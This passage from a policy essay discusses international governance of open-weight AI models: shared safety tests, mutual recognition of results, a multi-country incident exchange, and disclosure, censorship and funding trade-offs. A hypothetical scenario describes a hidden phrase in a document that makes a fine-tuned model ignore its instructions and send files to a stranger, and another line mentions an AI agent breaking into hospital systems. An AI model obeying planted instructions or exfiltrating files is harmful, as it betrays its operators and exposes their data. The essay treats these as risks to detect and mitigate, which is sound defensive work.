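The institutes would also have to use the same test settings, such as the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one that allows ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of recording at least one success. Two governments could therefore use the same task and disagree about whether the model is safe, which is why the network's guidance on comparability matters.

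Access to computing would be a harder problem. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI models need. A country without these chips would have to rent computing from abroad, and could end up writing tests for others to run, as Kenya's institute has done. A shared fund for computing would help such countries more than an extra seat at meetings.

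The core could also shrink to only what nobody objected to, or split in two. At a UN summit in July, a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative and invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. If that produced a separate core, developers would have to put their models through both sets of tests or choose one.

### Mutual recognition of test results

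A developer that has passed a test in one country may have to repeat it in another. Under mutual recognition, the second country accepts the first one's result. Mutual recognition is a form of what Faveri and colleagues call regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules.

The Korean company would give its weights and test records to an approved laboratory in Seoul. The laboratory would run the tests and issue a certificate listing the model's hash, the settings and the scores. A Korean agency would check that the laboratory was competent, and inspectors from other countries would periodically check the agency's work. Brazil's regulator would then use the Korean scores to make its own decision.

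Governments can accept each other's test scores more easily than each other's verdicts. Brazil could trust South Korea's finding that a model resisted 95% of hijacking attempts and still require 99% for models used by banks. The model would not need a second test, and Brazil would keep control of its own rules.

Countries do not yet seem to have a system for recognising one another's AI safety tests, but computer security has a close equivalent. More than 30 countries, including Germany, India, Japan and the United States, belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement and accept one another's certificates for the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Only some members issue certificates, so a country can benefit without paying for its own laboratories. Members automatically recognise only the less demanding certificates and can make exceptions for national security.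 China is not a member, which suggests that recognition between rivals is hard even for mature technology.

The certificate would apply to one set of weights, and fine-tuning an open model changes them. A short retest of refusals and resistance to hijacking might be enough for most adapted models, but someone would have to pay for it, and individuals make many of these models.

Developers could also look for the most lenient laboratory. Faveri and colleagues list such venue shopping among the problems that interoperability should prevent. Random retests would discourage it, and they are easy to organise for open models because nobody needs the developer's permission. If a country's laboratories kept reporting better scores than the retests produced, other countries could stop accepting their certificates.

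### An incident exchange with hosts in several countries

Tests before release will miss some faults, so countries also need a way to warn one another about faults found later. SAFE, the reporting system proposed by the US-based Open Secure AI Alliance, would collect reports through that alliance. An exchange for these reports could instead have hosts in several countries, such as Brazil, China, Germany and the United States, each with its own records and staff.

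A single host can be forced to exclude participants. In 2019, FIRST, a US-registered association of security response teams, suspended Huawei because of American export rules. With several hosts, a company cut off by one could still report to another and receive warnings from it.

Security teams already use software that works this way. With the open-source program MISP, each organisation runs its own copy and chooses which records to pass on. FIRST maintains a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share a message.

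Independent researchers, hosting platforms and companies that run models would supply the reports. Each report would contain a short warning and a confidential technical file. The host that received it would try to reproduce the fault on the original weights, and a host in another country would do the same. If both succeeded, they could issue the warning without the other hosts' agreement, so no government could block it. Only the two hosts and the model's developer would normally see the technical file.

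This system would fail if companies did not report, and a competitor might send false reports to damage a rival's model. The second check would catch most false reports, but it could not stop a government from ordering a host on its territory to hand over the confidential files. Each host should therefore hold as few of these files as possible.

China and the United States have taken a small step in this direction. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not by itself warn companies in other countries, such as one in São Paulo.

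### A flaw in a Chinese base model

Suppose a Chinese company has published a small language model that people have adapted thousands of times. A Brazilian bank has fine-tuned it to answer customers. A German manufacturer has built a compressed copy into the maintenance software for its machines. An American start-up uses an American model in its coding assistant and doesn't know that the model was built on the Chinese one.

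The German manufacturer then discovers that a certain phrase hidden in a document makes the software ignore its instructions and send files to a stranger. Its engineers download the original weights and find the same flaw, so their own changes did not cause it. They report the flaw to the German host, and the Brazilian host confirms it.

The hosts now have to reach several groups.

- The Chinese developer needs the technical file, because it is best placed to correct the original weights.
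- Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can put a notice on the model and contact people who have published versions of it.
- Cloud providers can warn customers who run it on their servers.
- The Brazilian bank, the American start-up and everyone else who uses the model need to know which versions are affected and how to protect themselves.

The American start-up is the hardest of the three companies to find. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for identifying a model's base model, even if its publisher does not disclose it, and a proposal for a searchable map of public models. People can defeat these techniques with some effort, and the techniques cannot find private copies, whose owners will learn of the flaw only from a public warning.

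Existing laws would not get the warning to everyone. If attackers were already using the flaw, EU law would give the German manufacturer 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning. If the flaw had exposed personal data, the manufacturer would normally have 72 hours to tell its data protection authority, and the Brazilian bank three working days to tell Brazil's. The American start-up's duties would depend on its state and industry. These laws mostly require companies to inform their own authorities and customers, so the German manufacturer could obey all of them without the Brazilian bank hearing of the flaw.

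The law also limits what the companies and hosts may share.

| Information | Main legal limit | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions, symptoms and temporary protections | Few limits, if it contains no customer details | Everyone |
| The hidden phrase and how to exploit it | Chinese rules on unpublished flaws; US export rules if the developer is on the Entity List | The developer and the two hosts that check the flaw |
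| Records of customers' conversations | Data protection law in Brazil and the EU | Nobody else, unless the company removes personal data |

China's 2021 rules on security flaws require suppliers of software and other network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours. They also forbid people to share information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. It is unclear whether model weights count as a network product, but a cautious developer would probably assume they do. In December 2021, the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a serious flaw in the Log4j software.

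The Chinese developer could therefore receive the German report and warn its users, but might not be allowed to send its own unpublished analysis to the German host. The ministry might also learn how to exploit the flaw before the Brazilian bank had protected itself.

If the developer were on the Entity List, US export rules could also stop the American host from sending it unpublished details, as they could with SAFE's confidential reports. The German host could send its own engineers' findings, but it could not simply forward restricted American material.

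### Why nobody can impose the fix

Suppose the developer publishes corrected weights two weeks later. Downloaded copies do not update themselves, so the correction works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, as Tse and colleagues note.

Switching to the new version takes work. The Brazilian bank has to download the new weights, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. The German manufacturer has to compress the new model and install it on machines in factories, some of which have no internet connection. The American start-up has to wait for the publisher of the American model to do its part first. Any of them might decide the old version works well enough and keep using it.

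Governments can pressure the companies they regulate. A European authority could order the German manufacturer to stop selling the faulty software, and Brazil's central bank could demand that the bank replace its model. Neither would have authority over a hobbyist in another country, and the developer's licence would usually let people keep using the old version.

Protections that each company can apply itself are the most useful thing the exchange can distribute. The bank could block the hidden phrase within hours and stop its assistant from sending files, without waiting for new weights. Attackers might find other phrases with the same effect, but the limit on sending files would still help.

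Gomes argues that open models will probably need an international body that functions like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body could inspect large data centres and set rules for the chips in them. It could not inspect every copy of a small model, because inspectors cannot count files on private laptops the way they count uranium.

### Whether small groups act faster

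A few companies with the same problem can agree in days on something that would take dozens of governments years. If an AI agent is breaking into hospital computer systems, the response shouldn't have to wait for a quorum of 25 countries. Adding members also means more translations and legal reviews, and more chances for an unrelated dispute to delay the work. The UN's first Dialogue took six months of consultations and produced a summary of the discussion.

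But a small group is not always quick. The institutes' network has only ten members, but it took about 20 months to produce its first guidance. Its members are governments and the EU, which have to agree on wording, so a group's speed may depend as much on the kind of members it has as on their number.

Countries can also divide the work. Two hosts could confirm a flaw and issue a warning within a day, under rules many countries had already approved. The objection holds for emergencies, but it does not justify letting a few companies permanently decide what counts as an incident or who receives warnings.

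### Sharing dangerous findings

A detailed safety report can also show an attacker how to exploit a model. If 40 governments receive the phrase that hijacks a popular model, one of them may use the phrase or fail to keep it secret. WAICO's signatories include Iran and Russia, which Western governments accuse of cyberattacks. Western intelligence agencies also collect software flaws for their own use. A developer might reasonably prefer to tell five trusted companies instead of sharing the phrase with every government.

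The usual answer is to separate low-risk information from sensitive information. In an article summarised by AISI, Canada's safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test, but should hold back dangerous biological and hacking questions and the details of successful jailbreaks. Participants in the Brookings discussion similarly distinguished what companies should tell the public from what they should tell evaluators.

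For the flawed Chinese model, everyone would get the list of affected versions and the advice to limit file access. Only the few people who needed the hidden phrase to check or correct the fault would get it. This wouldn't hurt most businesses, because they can block an attack without knowing how it works.

The separation is imperfect. Attackers who read a warning that a model mishandles documents know where to look, and they can download the model to search for the flaw. Once the developer publishes corrected weights, attackers can compare them with the old ones. Secrecy therefore delays attacks on an open model less than on a closed one, but even a week's delay may give a bank enough time to protect itself.

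This objection still applies to sharing unpatched flaws, so the group that sees them should be small. A seat in a forum should not entitle a government to join that group. Members should qualify by being able to check or repair the flaw, so the group would sometimes include a Chinese developer and exclude an American agency.

### Blocking and censorship

Governments may join a forum to weaken it. One country can hold up a test that would embarrass its companies if decisions require consensus, while majority voting lets a bloc push through a definition of safety that suits its members. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 warns that WAICO could make China's approach seem normal. Caster argues that this approach means accepting state control of information in practice.

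If such a bloc controlled the core tests, the refusals China's rules require could count as safe everywhere. An international label would give censorship more authority than a national rule could. A developer in Nairobi might adopt the label for commercial reasons and pass the refusals on to its users.

Limiting the core to harms that nearly every government recognises, such as stolen passwords and help with weapons, would reduce this risk. Countries could keep political rules in national additions, which would be scored separately. A country that disliked a test could decline to use it but could not stop others from using it.

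Excluding China also has drawbacks. Veronika Blablová, also writing for CEIAS, notes that standards may spread more through the models people use than through official documents, and Chinese models will keep spreading whether or not Beijing helps set the standards. Blablová adds that WAICO could make AI safer if it led to more rigorous testing of those models.

Political interference remains a danger, because governments will also argue about which harms are political. China might try to interfere, but so might the United States, which already requires ideological neutrality from the models its agencies buy and could press for a similar test abroad. Good voting rules can expose interference and limit its reach, but they cannot stop a government from pressuring its own developers or a host in its territory.

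### Whether American leadership would make models safer

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. The country has many of the best safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, and some safety research needs a lot of computing. American laboratories are therefore better placed to find ways to remove dangerous abilities and build safeguards that users cannot easily strip out. New releases would spread these methods around the world. If the United States withdrew from open models, people elsewhere would still use Chinese ones, some of which may be more dangerous.

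Hedlin also thinks strong American open models would make an agreement with China easier. If both countries published such models, both would have to accept limits. If only China did, an American proposal for limits could look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

To achieve this, the US government would promise to pay companies that published models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin suggests tens of billions of dollars, paid only when the models are delivered. Federal agencies would favour secure American open models where they suited the work. Companies that make closed models could sell other American companies the right to train on those models' outputs.

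The point about research is convincing. A well-funded laboratory might invent a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, which a committee of 40 governments will not do. But having the most computing capacity does not mean that companies will use it for open models or safety. The best American open model still trails the best Chinese one, and CAISI did not find every Chinese model easy to hijack.

Most of this is compatible with including other countries, since the United States could pay for better models and still help govern them jointly. Hedlin wants the United States to seek mutual standards and to share safety methods with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

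But the payments would give one government a lot of influence over everyone else's standards. If the US government offered tens of billions of dollars for models that passed its safety criteria, those criteria could become the norm for users in Brazil and Germany, who had no say in them. The US could reduce this influence by adopting the shared core of tests and paying foreign experts to write some of the additions.

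### Including governments or including developers

Giving Brazil a seat in a shared governance body does not give a vote to a Brazilian who adapts a model for rural clinics, and the government may not share that person's priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN Dialogue, governments were the only group to put building countries' skills and resources first, while most other groups put safety first.

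None of the existing bodies gives independent developers a vote. The institutes' network invites companies and civil society groups to some meetings. The UN panel chooses experts as individuals, and the Dialogue lets other organisations speak. According to SESEC, WAICO's council can admit other countries and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but the article doesn't mention a similar role for companies or developers. Magliveras notes that WAICO can accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves.

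Adding industry alliances to a shared forum would give large companies a vote alongside governments, but it would still leave out the individuals who publish many of the models people download.

Local developers and users have different roles and needs in each of the three designs. They should help choose which harms the core tests cover, because they know which scams and medical errors occur locally. Under mutual recognition, they need cheap retests and a way to appeal results. In an incident exchange, they should be able to report a flaw to any host, get a reply and receive public warnings without joining anything.

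Developers of widely used adaptations could also elect a few members of the committee that chooses the tests, with a public fund to pay for their time. Elections would be hard to run because one person can open many accounts and some accounts belong to AI agents. The committee could start with randomly selected developers whose identities it had checked, and ask users' groups such as hospital associations to name others. These members would still represent only part of a very large group, but they could question a rule before it took effect.
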